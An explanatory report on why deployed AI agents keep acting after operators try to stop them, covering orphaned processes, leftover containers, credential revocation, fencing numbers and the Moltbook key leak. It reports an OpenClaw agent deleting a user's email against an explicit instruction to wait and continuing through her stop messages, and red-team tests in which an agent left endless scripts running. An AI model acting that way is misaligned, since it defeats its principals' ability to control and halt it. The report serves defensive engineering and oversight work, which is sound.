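# Shutdown failure in deployed AI agents: partial shutdowns, leftover runtimes and the limits of credential rotation

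## What a running agent consists of and what has to stop

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as sending email or running code, over many steps. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software and update records, and an agent may work for hours or days between human checks. An agent's runtime is the running software that executes it, meaning its processes, memory, tool calls and schedules. An instance is one running copy of an agent, and several instances can share the same name and password. A shutdown failure happens when an operator stops an agent but part of its runtime keeps acting.

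After pressing stop, the operator needs to know what can still act. An agent usually consists of several programs, and a stop button may reach only one of them. A stop that ends some of these programs but leaves others able to act is a partial shutdown.

The fault in such cases lies in the software around the model. Whether a model complies with a request to stop is a separate question, which Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested in *ShutdownMod* by inserting stop requests into recorded agent sessions and counting how often seven models carried on. The questions are separate because a model can do nothing by itself. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request. The program that holds the mail account sends the email, so an operator can halt that program whatever text the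 model produces. Even if the model complies with a request to stop, an email it requested a minute earlier may already be in an outgoing queue to which the model has no connection.

### The parts of a refund agent

In an invented example, a shop runs an agent that reads its support inbox and issues refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. A program called the control loop sends the email to a language model, which returns text naming an action, in this case looking up the order. The loop starts a tool process that queries the order database, then passes the result back to the model. The model returns a second action, a $40 refund. The loop puts the refund in a queue, and a worker program picks it up and sends it to the payment service.

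Other software surrounds this loop. A supervisor starts the agent's processes and restarts them when they end. A scheduled job opens the inbox every ten minutes. The agent also starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, which writes to the courier about damaged parcels. A memory file holds notes on past customers. The mailbox and the payment account each require a credential, which is a secret or token that a service accepts as proof of who is calling and what the caller may do.

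| Part | Role in the refund agent | What ends it | What survives if only this part ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Turn an email into a proposed action | Blocking requests to the model, or closing the model account | Actions already requested; the control loop, which may retry or call another model |
| Control loop | Sends text to the model and carries out the reply | Ending its process | Tool processes, queued refunds, scheduled jobs and sub-agents; a supervisor that may start the loop again |
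| Tool processes | Query orders, call outside services | Ending each process and any process it started | The loop, which can start new ones; requests that a service has already accepted |
| Supervisor | Restarts the loop when it ends | Disabling it in the host's settings | Often the loop that it started, which runs on until something else ends it |
| Scheduled jobs | Open the inbox every ten minutes | Deleting or disabling the schedule | A run already under way, and everything that run has queued |
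| Queued work | Holds approved refunds until a worker is free | Emptying the queue and stopping its workers | Refunds that a worker has already taken; the loop, which can add more |
| Sub-agents | Write to the courier | Stopping each one, or a stop that the parent passes on | The parent, which can start another; anything the sub-agent launched |
| Stored memory | Keeps notes and saved progress | Deleting it, or preventing new runs from loading it | All running parts; copies that a running loop has already read |
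| Credentials | Open the mailbox and the payment account | Revocation by the service that issued them | Every process, and access through any other credential |

The table treats each part as a separate program. In a small agent, several parts run in one process and stop when it stops. In a larger agent, they may run on different companies' machines. Perez notes that the model and the program that drives it ordinarily run on servers operated by different firms.

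These parts are common. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked the documentation and source code of five widely used agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT. All five had a control loop and a memory that outlasts a session. All five could also start other processes, run sub-agents and work on a schedule, although some agents had only partial versions of these functions or had them off by default.

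The rows that cause operators the most trouble are those for parts that restart other parts. Supervisors are designed to do this, as is software for "durable execution", which records a program's progress so that it can resume after a crash or restart. Restate's *What is an Agent Runtime?*, a page from a company that sells such software, recommends it for agents that run for a long time or wait for people. If an operator kills the refund agent's process from outside, the effect may be much like a crash, and the recovery software may resume the half-finished refund where it stopped. To prevent this, the operator has to cancel the run in the recovery software's records. Restate lists cancelling, killing and pausing a run as controls that the runtime offers.

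(Restate also separates the "harness", which runs the control loop, from the "runtime", which executes and manages the agent in production, while conceding that the boundaries are not standardized. Runtime has the wider meaning here and takes in both, since either can go on acting.)

Closing the agent's window may not stop any of the parts in the table. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a background program owns each agent session independently of the client, the program a person uses to talk to the agent, so the session keeps running when the client disconnects. Messages between agents stay in a queue while the recipient is idle, so an agent that becomes active again can receive instructions that another agent sent before the operator changed plans.

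Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives a similar inventory for agents under test: a stopped agent may leave behind a program it launched, work it passed to another agent, an action scheduled for later, or saved instructions that affect other software. Lu adds that stopping an agent can also trigger a task, because a program may be set to start one when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. The operator then has to disable that task before ending the agent. If the agent provides a service that must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over first. In a test environment, the evaluator controls most of the machinery. The refund agent's operator has the same dependencies but less control, because the payment service, the mail provider and the model all belong to someone else.

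The table does not cover money already paid out. Once the payment service has sent $40 to the customer, stopping every part of the agent does not reverse the payment, and the shop has to recover the money some other way.

### Five operations that people call shutdown

Telling the agent to stop is the mildest operation. The operator types a message, and the control loop includes it in the next call to the model. If the loop is waiting for a slow tool to finish, the message may wait too. The message works only if the model responds by ending the task. The queue, the schedule and any sub-agents don't receive it unless someone has written software to pass it on.

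To cancel a single task, the operator or the agent itself identifies the task by its ID, and the software marks it as cancelled and tries to end it. Everything else continues, which is often what the operator wants. The shop, for example, may want to cancel one customer's refund and keep the inbox open. Cancellation tends to fail at the link between the ID and the process that does the work.

Li and colleagues tested this link on three coding agents that developers run from a command line. They ran each agent in a fresh container, an isolated software environment with no internet access, and judged the outcome from the state of the container instead of the reports from the agent's tools. Claude Code's tool for stopping a task reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running in all five runs. Codex CLI stopped the task properly by sending an interrupt to the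 terminal session running it. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them, and the identifiers it listed belonged to the wrapper shell that had launched each process, not to the process itself. With only five runs per agent, the researchers calculate that a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent, so they claim only that they saw no exception. The results also apply only to the versions tested, and a vendor could fix the fault in the next release. Still, the Claude Code result shows that a success message and an empty task list are poor evidence that work has ended.

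The process that kept running after Claude Code stopped is an example of orphaned work, which is any task, thread, job or sub-agent that continues after whatever started it has ended. On Linux and similar systems, a process whose parent exits becomes a child of init, the system's first process, and keeps running.

Killing a process ends all of it, rather than a single task. The operating system stops every thread (a line of work that shares the process's memory) at once, whether or not the program cooperates. Processes it started earlier can survive, as can any work it handed to a queue or an outside service. Supervisors are also designed to restart a killed control loop, so killing the refund agent without changing the supervisor's settings might stop it for only a few seconds.

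Removing a deployment tells the hosting platform to stop running the agent and to stop starting it. This reaches further than a kill because it covers the supervisor and any schedules the platform holds, but it does not cover a timer on another machine or a queue managed by another service. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of public documentation for thirty agents, found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for twenty of them. It found no documented way for four (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n), although those agents act without supervision. On some enterprise platforms, the only choices were to stop every agent or to retract the deployment. The survey did not include tests, so it does not show whether the documented controls for the twenty agents stop all their parts.

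An operator can withdraw an agent's access by revoking a credential or disabling an account, so that a service the agent calls, such as a payment service, refuses its next request. This is the operation to use when nobody knows how many instances are running or where they are, because it does not require finding them. The processes keep running, though, and may retry, fill logs, spend money on model calls, or use any other credentials they hold.

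Perez approaches the same problem by location and counts at least six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the computing hardware, and the power supply. A halt at any one of them is partial. Stopping the model does not cancel tool calls already issued. Shutting down the program's server leaves the model available to its other callers. Cutting the power stops only what runs locally and may destroy the logs of what the agent did. A sensible way to stop the refund agent is therefore to disable the schedule and the supervisor, end the loop and its descendants, empty the queue, revoke the credentials, and then look for anything still running. If wrong refunds are going out at that moment, revoking the payment credential should come first.

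### Credentials, revocation and rotation

Many services issue an agent a pair of credentials. The agent presents a short-lived access token with each request and uses a longer-lived refresh token to obtain new access tokens. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, explains that agents need some such arrangement because a long task can outlast its first access token. However, this also means that an instance the operator has lost track of can keep renewing its own access.

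Revocation makes an issued credential invalid before it expires. If an operator revokes only the access token, the agent may use the refresh token to obtain another. Revoking only the refresh token can leave the current access token working for a time that varies by service.

Rotation replaces a credential with a new one. It stops a faulty instance only if the old credential is revoked or expires and the instance cannot obtain the new one. Suppose the shop suspects that a faulty instance is still issuing refunds, so it creates a new payment key and gives it to a fresh instance. If nobody revokes the old key, the payment service accepts refunds from both instances until that key expires. If every instance reads its key from a shared store before each refund, the faulty instance gets the new key too, and revoking the old key does not stop it.

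Shared credentials also make revocation imprecise. If three instances use one payment key, the payment service cannot tell them apart by the key alone, so revoking it stops refunds from all three. The faulty instance's mailbox credential is separate and still works, so that instance can keep reading customers' email and promising refunds it can no longer pay.

South argues that an organization retiring an agent should revoke the agent's current credentials and also delete its identity, meaning the account or record the credentials belong to, in every connected system. An identity that remains can be used to issue new credentials later.

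### What "zombie" means

Vendors use "zombie agent" to mean several different things. JumpCloud's *What Are Zombie Agents?* defines it as a process that still runs in the background without a useful purpose, cut off from its human owner or from monitoring. In *Zombie Agents*, written for the identity-security company Saviynt, Gooch (2026) uses it for an agent that nobody owns and whose access remains valid. NHIMG's *Zombie Agent*, a glossary entry from a publisher on non-human identities, defines it as an agent that stays active after its purpose or project has ended or its owner is gone, and notes that definitions vary across vendors. NHIMG's separate entry *Zombie AI* applies the word to a compromised agent that keeps using its privileges. The academic security paper *Zombie Agents* (2026) uses the term in a related sense, for an agent under an attacker's lasting control.

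In the cases that follow, a zombie runtime is a runtime that can still act after its operator believes it has stopped. This can happen without an attacker, and the agent may have an attentive owner and a good purpose. The older operating-system term "zombie process" is narrower, meaning a process that has ended but still appears in the system's process list. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Code's leftover process was still running but missing from the list of tasks.

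## Chat bots that kept answering after their host showed them as removed

A leftover runtime can go unnoticed for weeks if it only reads a queue or updates a database. A leftover chat bot is easier to notice because its owner can message it and get a reply. Two owners described this on the support forum of Railway, which hosts customers' programs in containers. The forum shows only relative dates, which put both threads at about 2024.

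In *Rogue deployment*, alex-szy reported that a Telegram bot began answering every message twice after a failed update. The new version would not build, so the owner removed it and tried to redeploy the old one, which worked only after a change to the network settings. The logs then showed two instances of the bot, but Railway's web dashboard showed one live deployment (Railway's term for one release of a program). The owner removed the entire service, and the bot still answered. The only reply in the thread suggested a "phantom container" and asked for the project's ID. The thread gives no outcome.

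In the forum thread *2 instances running at the same time*, duhby removed the active instance of a Discord bot, and its host, Railway, reported that the service was not running. The bot still worked, and it could read the project's environment variables (settings and passwords that a host passes to a program) and reach the project's private network. duhby couldn't find the leftover copy, so reset the bot's token at Discord, which made the old token useless. Three deployments failed at the same moment, although the service was set to run only one copy. They crashed repeatedly until Railway removed them. Staff later matched the deployment IDs to containers, reported that these had shut down a couple of hours earlier, and asked whether any activity remained. The forum lists the thread as solved, but the thread shows no answer from duhby.

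A third owner, crissky, deleted both the deployment and the service of a Telegram bot, but the bot kept running until staff found its container and shut it down (*ghost container running*).

These accounts are old and anecdotal, and none of the threads mentions a language model. Owners also sometimes misread what they see. In *Duplicate Deployments Running Simultaneously Under Same Service*, msaadullah blamed two simultaneous deployments for a Discord bot that would not stop, but a reply pointed out that one of them had never finished building. Still, an agent can run the same way these bots do. Railway's *Deploy an AI-Powered Bot for Discord or Telegram* now tells customers how to host a bot that calls a language model, using the same kind of always-on service.

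### The same fault in 2026

Railway customers reported leftover containers again in 2026, this time with better evidence. Their programs were background workers and schedulers. None was confirmed to be an agent, but agents rely on both types of program.

manjitjohal (2026), in *container still running despite being deleted*, deleted a worker service on July 1 during a migration. The worker kept checking the customer's database about once a minute, took real jobs from the queue, and corrupted data because its code was out of date. It ran on when the customer deleted the whole project on July 10. Railway's staff stopped it early the next morning and explained what had happened.

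Deleting the service sent the program a signal to exit. The program ignored the signal because it lacked the code to handle it, which Linux requires of the first process in a container. After a grace period, Railway killed the program by force. The container's restart policy treated the forced kill as a crash, so Railway started the program again, and Railway's cleanup no longer tracked it. Railway was acting as the program's supervisor, and the customer had no way to control that.

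In another case that July, two leftover containers ran old code for four weeks and wrote incorrect data to a production database daily. In *Orphaned containers from deleted service still connected to our DB*, their owner, prashantgit (2026), blamed a service deleted on July 14. Railway staff traced the containers to a different service, where a removal had got stuck on June 23, and attributed this to a bug in Railway's software.

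The same problem can occur on hosts other than Railway. According to Microsoft's *Azure container instance continues to run after the stop or delete command*, a container on its cloud service may keep running and incurring charges after a stop or delete command. The suggested remedy is to create a new container with the same resource ID in the same region, which makes Azure delete the old one.

### Why the dashboard can be wrong

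A host keeps a record of which services should be running. When a customer deletes a service, the host updates the record and tells the server to stop the service's container. A dashboard that reads the record may show the service as removed before the container has stopped. If the stop fails and nothing later checks the record against the server, the dashboard will keep showing the service as removed while it is still running.

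Support staff can make the same mistake if they consult the same record. *Container from a deleted project is still running and reachable* (hgimonet, 2026) describes a container from a deleted project that had answered web requests for five days. Railway's automated support replied that the account showed no remaining services, so the container should be gone too. The customer had better evidence, because the container was still returning its uptime. In another 2026 thread, eraysaltik's *Old worker containers not killed after deploy + service delete/recreate*, a staff member could see only one active container for a worker service, while the customer's queue server listed connections from two more. Staff had already called the failure a known platform issue and later removed the extra containers.

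A bug in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and reach through chat apps, caused the opposite error by leaving finished scheduled runs marked as running. Wu Long explains in *Zombie Cron Sessions That Never Die* that the scheduler wrote "ok" in its own log but never updated the separate list of sessions. The cleanup routine removed only sessions marked as done, so a job that ran every 15 minutes added 96 false entries a day. These entries would have made it hard for an operator to spot a run that really had failed to stop.

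Even a correct redeployment briefly leaves two copies running. To avoid downtime, Railway starts the new version before stopping the old one, which it describes as a slight overlap. One customer wanted the old copy to stop first because both copies could write to the database. According to *Heroku deployment start/stop behavior (stop first, then start)*, the customer set the overlap to zero seconds and allowed 30 seconds for shutdown, but the new copy still started while the old one was closing. This rarely matters for a website, but a refund agent could issue the same refund twice during the overlap.

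A different error occurs when the host's control system loses its connection to one of its servers. The control system can't deliver a stop instruction or check whether the programs there are still running. It may start a replacement on another server and show one healthy copy. If the disconnected server can still reach the internet, the old copy can keep answering messages. In *How to do distributed locking*, an essay on coordinating programs across machines, Kleppmann (2016) makes the general point that a timed-out request does not prove the other machine is down, because the network may be slow.

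Sometimes the dashboard is right and a second copy of the bot is running somewhere else. In *Bot Responding more than 1 time*, solvfpz asked why a bot gave three answers to one sum, and a moderator suggested looking for a second service, or for one copy on the owner's computer and another on Railway. Developers often test a bot on a laptop with its real token, then deploy it and forget to stop the copy on the laptop. Automated tools can create copies too. In *Service creates a duplicate "phantom" deployment (no git commit) on every push*, staff traced the duplicates to the customer's own GitHub workflow, which deployed the program a second time whenever the code changed.

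### Finding the copy that is still live

Telegram identifies a bot by its token. If two copies use the same token, both reply under the same name and picture, so the person chatting with them can't tell which one wrote a message. To find out, the owner needs evidence from the copies themselves or from a service they connect to.

The April 2026 thread *Ghost Container*, by zanewithspoon, shows how an owner can find a hidden copy without the dashboard. A leftover scheduler was duplicating jobs, so a health check due every two minutes ran twice, about 16 seconds apart. The queue server's connection list included the extra scheduler's network address. An error log contained its hostname, because the old scheduler had requested a job that the current workers no longer recognized. Railway's staff had searched for that hostname and found nothing, but after the customer sent the connection list and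 log times, they identified a deployment from April 6 that had run for ten days with valid credentials.

The scheduler reconnected within seconds when its connections were closed. It also kept running after a restart of the queue server and a redeployment of all three of the customer's services.

Connection times can also reveal an old copy. prashantgit found the two stray containers because their database connections dated from June 23, and there had been about 90 deployments since. The owner planned to change the PostgreSQL database password as a precaution. PostgreSQL checks a password only when a connection opens, so a new password alone would have left the existing connections working.

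Owners can make this search easier by giving each instance its own identifier. In *Traffic served by two processes despite numReplicas*, scheduled jobs were running twice per cycle, and some of them called a payment provider. The customer suspected that two processes were running behind one reported instance and had prepared a header to identify which process sent each response. The owner of a chat bot could add an identifier to each reply during a test, and a reply without it would come from an older copy.

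Some platforms also limit simultaneous connections. Many Telegram bots fetch messages by sending a getUpdates request and waiting for an answer. If two copies do this with the same token, Telegram ends one request with a 409 conflict error. bandar-lab posted this error in *409 Etelegram Make sure only one bot instance is running*. The error shows that another copy is running, but not where. *OpenClaw Telegram not working*, a troubleshooting guide, lists a second OpenClaw installation, a developer's script and another host as possible causes.

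A conflict error just after a restart may be the harmless result of a request left open from before the restart. The OpenClaw code change *fix(telegram): abort in-flight getUpdates fetch on shutdown* addressed a request that could stay open for up to 30 seconds after the program was told to stop. If the error continues for several minutes, the owner should look for another running copy of the bot.

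### Locks, leases and fencing numbers

Engineers have older methods for keeping two copies from acting at once. A lock is a record that only one program may hold at a time, and the others wait until the holder releases it. If the holder crashes without releasing it, the others may wait forever. A lease is a lock that avoids this by expiring after a set time unless the holder renews it.

Expiry creates another problem, because the old holder may only be paused. Programs pause for ordinary reasons, such as an overloaded computer or a routine that halts everything to free memory. Kleppmann notes that freeing memory this way can occasionally take minutes. When the program resumes, it continues from its next instruction as if no time had passed.

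Kleppmann's remedy is a number that increases each time a program obtains the lease. Kleppmann calls it a fencing token, but "fencing number" is clearer here because the number doesn't grant access to anything. In the following invented timeline, two instances of the refund agent, A and B, write to the shop's order database under a 30-second lease.

| Time | Event | Highest number the database has accepted |
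|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A obtains the lease with number 33 and writes to the database | 33 |
| 10:00:10 | A pauses just before its next write | 33 |
| 10:00:30 | A's lease expires | 33 |
| 10:00:35 | B starts and obtains the lease with number 34 | 33 |
| 10:00:40 | B writes to the database | 34 |
| 10:01:10 | A wakes and sends its delayed write with number 33 | 34; the database rejects A's write |

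The database's check is a fence, which rejects requests from a stopped or outdated instance at the point where they would take effect. A could check its own lease before writing, but it might pause between the check and the write. The network can also delay a request after A has sent it. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub that delayed packets by about 90 seconds. *contrib/lock/README.md*, from the project that develops the coordination software etcd, provides a working demonstration of the failure and the same remedy.

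If A wakes between 10:00:35 and 10:00:40, the database has not yet received 34 and accepts A's write, even though B holds the lease. This gap matters more for shutdown than for ordinary handovers, because if an operator stops A without starting a replacement, the database never receives a higher number and A's old number stays valid. To stop A permanently, the operator has to raise the minimum number in the database directly.

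The method also requires the receiving service to run a check. The shop can add one to its own order database but not to Telegram's servers, and if an agent uses several outside providers, each of them has to add the check.

OpenClaw's gateway, the program that connects the agent to chat apps and manages its sessions, instead uses a lock that does not expire with age. According to the project's *Gateway lock* documentation page, a starting gateway must create a file identifying the process that owns its state directory, the folder that holds its saved data. A second gateway using the same directory waits up to five minutes, then gives up. It can take over only if the recorded process is dead or its process number now belongs to a different process. The gateway also claims a network port, which the operating system will not give to another program.

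This avoids the paused-holder problem on one machine, because the operating system can report whether a process still exists. If a healthy OpenClaw gateway is already running, a duplicate started by the Linux service manager systemd exits with a special code that prevents systemd from restarting it.

The file and the port are both local, however. Suppose someone moves OpenClaw from a laptop to a rented server and copies its settings, including the Telegram token. When the laptop next starts, its gateway finds no competing owner in its own folder and no other program on its own port, so it runs with the same token as the server's gateway. Telegram may report a conflict if both gateways fetch messages, but a scheduled job on the laptop that sends email through another service wouldn't trigger that error.

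### Moltbook and the agents anyone could post as

An owner who has stopped every copy of an agent may still see new posts under the agent's name if somebody else has its key. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and drew many OpenClaw users, gave each registered agent an API key, a credential the agent presented when it posted. Anyone with the key could post as that agent, as Kirk (2026) explains in *Agents run amok*, an analysis for the identity company Okta.

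The main first-hand account of the exposure is *Hacking Moltbook* by Wiz, a cloud-security company. Its researchers found that the site's database was open to the public and counted about 1.5 million agent keys, belonging to accounts registered by some 17,000 people. AI Hackers (2026), a site that tracked the incident, listed more than 32,000 affected agents but told readers to treat the figure as a rough guide. Wiz's count is more reliable because its researchers examined the database directly. Gizmodo reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, an independent security researcher, also found every agent's keys exposed.

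Moltbook may well have then reset all the keys, but the public evidence for this is thin. VKTR, a trade publication, reports that Moltbook went offline briefly and forced a reset of every agent's key, but gives no source for the reset. Wiz's detailed timeline lists changes to database permissions but no reset. On February 3, AI Hackers still marked the reset as unconfirmed, noting that Moltbook had made no official statement about it. Owners may not have been able to change keys themselves at first, since BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication* advised them to do so "if that feature becomes available".

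A reset would have made the copied keys useless, but it could not have shown who wrote earlier posts, because the owner's agent and a stranger with its key would have posted under the same name.

The database fault also let people change posts without any agent's key. According to Wiz's timeline, the first fix closed the table of keys at 23:29 UTC on January 31. The researchers could still edit existing posts after that fix, and they changed one as a test. Moltbook blocked such edits at 00:44 on February 1. Even a post that an agent had written could therefore have been altered by the time someone read it. To establish the original text, Moltbook would have needed access logs or an older copy of the database, and issuing new keys would not have helped. Wiz says the exposure raises doubts about the integrity of posts, votes and reputation scores from that period.

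Private messages between agents contained other credentials, including keys for OpenAI's services. Moltbook could not secure these by resetting its own keys. OpenAI account holders had to revoke their keys through OpenAI.

A valid Moltbook key did not show that an AI agent had written a post. Wiz found that people could post through the same interface with a simple script, and Moltbook had no check to tell them apart from agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* concludes that an account labelled as an agent could belong to a genuine agent, a hijacked one, a human's script or a human typing directly.

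Kirk recommends replacing long-lived keys with short-lived tokens that an intermediary issues on behalf of a known user, and recording each grant and action. A copied token would then soon expire, and an owner could check whether a suspicious post matched a token issued to their own agent. But the record would need to identify the instance as well as the user, or a forgotten copy on the owner's laptop would look the same as the agent on the server.

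## An OpenClaw agent that went on deleting email after being told to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini with access to her email. She works on making AI systems do what people intend. Unlike the owners on Railway's forum, who had trouble finding the copy that was still running, Yue could watch her agent at work from her phone, but she still couldn't stop it.

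According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from some accounts when Yue pointed it at a personal inbox. She asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting without asking. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts in a blog entry and describes her screenshots, which show four messages she sent between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. while the agent kept running commands. Yue wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her later message telling the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she had "killed all the processes on the host".

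Yue blamed the deletions on compaction. When a long session nearly fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), OpenClaw replaces older text with a shorter summary. The same email routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she concluded that the summary had dropped her instruction to wait.

OpenClaw has a step meant to prevent such losses. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenClaw agents from the same month, explains that the software prompts the agent to save important information to a file before compaction. The model chooses what is important, so an instruction can still get lost. Yue was not certain of the cause. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had deleted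 all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's configuration files, but might have missed something.

The extent of the loss is also uncertain. The figure of "hundreds of emails" comes from the agent's reply to Yue, not from a count of the mailbox. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* gives the same figure in one place but says in another that the agent deleted all her email, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says the agent "reportedly tried to delete" it. Yue's quoted posts don't mention whether she recovered anything. The commands in her screenshots moved mail to the trash folder, where Gmail ordinarily keeps it for 30 days, so she could probably have restored most of it.

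According to the same reply, the agent had written a new rule into its memory file, requiring her approval before any bulk operation. Compaction does not erase a saved file, so the rule should last longer than a chat instruction. But it is still only an instruction to the model, and it would not make the next run easier to stop.

### Why the messages did not stop it

Compaction may explain why the deletions began. It doesn't explain why they continued after Yue objected.

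OpenClaw can stop a run from chat without involving the model. Its gateway compares each incoming message with a fixed list and aborts the run if the whole message matches an entry. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that before late February the list contained the command "/stop" and the single words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". None of Yue's messages was on it. The change added two of her phrases, and the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list a third. OpenClaw published that version on February 25, two days after Willison's entry.

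| Time | Yue's message | On the old list? | On the list in 2026.2.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

If Yue was running a version with the old list, the gateway would have treated all four messages as ordinary conversation. The single word "stop" would probably have aborted the run.

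A message must still exactly match an entry on the longer list, presumably so that a sentence such as "stop by the shop" doesn't abort anything. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the list. Someone watching their email being deleted is unlikely to remember which words work, and the list also changes between versions. The current one in OpenClaw's *FAQ* includes "halt" and no longer includes "wait".

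A message that matches nothing goes to the model, and a setting determines when. By default, OpenClaw now passes the message on at the next break between steps of the current run. Two other options hold it until the run ends, and a fourth aborts the run and starts again with the new message. If Yue's agent was using either of the options that wait, "Do not do that" would have stayed in a queue until the agent had finished deleting.

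Even the default can leave a long gap before a message takes effect. One command in Yue's screenshots included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that command was a loop, it could have trashed batch after batch of email without another call to the model, and her messages would have had no effect until it finished.

Once the model receives the message, the result depends on how it interprets the words. "Do not do that" doesn't specify what "that" is, so the model might treat it as an objection to the last command and propose a different way to clear the inbox. The Indian Express reports that the agent ignored Yue's orders, but the screenshots can't show whether the model had received them yet.

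A stop can also go to the wrong session. In OpenClaw, "/stop" aborts the current run in one conversation, clears the messages waiting there and stops any sub-agents started from it. A scheduled job can run in its own session, so a stop typed into WhatsApp would not reach it. This was probably not Yue's problem, because the agent's commands were appearing in the same chat as her messages.

### What killing the processes can miss

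The operating system can end a process regardless of what the model is doing or how many messages are waiting. All Things How, a technical guide site, warns readers not to confuse the chat command "/stop", which ends the agent's session, with "openclaw gateway stop", which a person types on the computer to stop the gateway. Yue needed to stop the gateway, but she could only use the chat from her phone. A remote login to the Mac mini would have let her stop it without running to the computer. She might also have withdrawn the agent's access through her Google account, which works from any device.

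Killing only the gateway might not have been enough, because a mail-trashing loop it had started could have kept running. Yue avoided this by killing all the processes.

OpenClaw's recovery documentation covers leftover processes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which OpenClaw can run as a child process. The child may keep running if the gateway stops without cleaning up, so the gateway records its own identity and the child's in a database before the child can begin work. When the gateway next starts, and again before it launches another Codex process, it looks for orphans, which are recorded children whose original parent is gone. It checks each one's process number, start time and process group (a set of processes that can receive a signal together), along with a fingerprint of the command that started it where one exists. Relying on the process number alone would be unsafe because operating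 systems reuse process numbers. The gateway then ends the orphan and any descendants it can find. If it can't confirm that the orphan is gone, it doesn't start another Codex process.

OpenClaw acknowledges that this check can't find a descendant process that changed parent before the check ran. For example, if Codex starts a shell, and the shell starts a script and then exits, the script gets a new parent and a search down the process tree from Codex no longer finds it. The check also misses child processes that an older version of OpenClaw started without recording them, and it leaves alone any process recorded in another installation's folder. Windows has no equivalent check.

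The cleanup runs only when the gateway starts or launches Codex again. If an owner kills the gateway and leaves it off, an orphaned process can keep running until somebody finds it. The check helps avoid a second Codex process after a crash, but it can't replace looking for leftover processes by hand when shutting OpenClaw down.

Linux offers a more reliable method, called a control group. Every process that a service starts belongs to the service's group and stays there even after its parent process exits. By default, systemd stops a service by ending everything in its group, including the script in the example above. Shutting down a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, similarly ends everything running inside it. Neither method stops work that the agent has passed to another machine.

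Killing the agent also leaves its schedules and restart settings unchanged. On a Mac, a system program called launchd can restart the gateway, and two kinds of schedule that Shapira and colleagues describe would then resume. One is the heartbeat, a prompt the gateway sends the model every 30 minutes by default, telling it to follow a checklist stored in a file. The other is cron jobs, which run at set times. If an owner kills the agent in the evening and starts the computer the next morning, an unfinished clean-up on the checklist could begin again. To prevent this, the owner has to disable the automatic start, then review the checklist and cron jobs before turning the gateway back on.

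### Scripts with no end in "Agents of Chaos"

Yue's agent was in the middle of a task when she tried to stop it. Shapira and colleagues found that an agent could also leave programs running after it finished a conversation. They connected each OpenClaw agent to email and the chat service Discord, and gave it its own virtual machine, which ran day and night and on which it could run any command. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

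In one group of tests, a researcher who did not own the agents tried to get them into endless loops. The researcher first asked an agent called Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed, but Ash finished after about three minutes.

For the second attempt, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and watch the file for signs that it was out of date. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. Both scripts looped with no condition for ending. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

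In another attempt, the researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages. The agents did so for about an hour before ending the scheduled jobs that ran the exchange. Flux had also created a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

A stop phrase would have been little help with Ash's scripts, because it aborts a run and Ash's run was already over. For background processes started by the agent's command tool, OpenClaw's FAQ tells owners to ask the agent to run a kill command with the right session ID, so the owner again depends on the model to stop the process. Stopping the whole virtual machine would have been more reliable, though anything set to start with the machine would run again when it restarted.

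These tests show that such leftovers can occur, but Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not estimate how common they are. They also let people other than the owner give the agents instructions, against OpenClaw's security advice. Their agents rarely created scheduled jobs unless the owner told them to, and scheduled jobs often failed to run before an upgrade on February 10, two days after the hour-long exchange. Flux's job may therefore have existed without working properly.

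The researchers designed the loop tests after a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. A person had actually been prompting them every few messages, but the owner couldn't tell that from the chat alone.

### Stopping at once or letting a program finish

Stopping a process forcefully can also cause damage. OpenClaw has a separate chat command, "!stop", that ends background shell processes, and before version 2026.3.24 it ended them too abruptly. OSV's *CVE-2026-35667* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, lists this flaw with a medium severity score of 6.9 out of 10.

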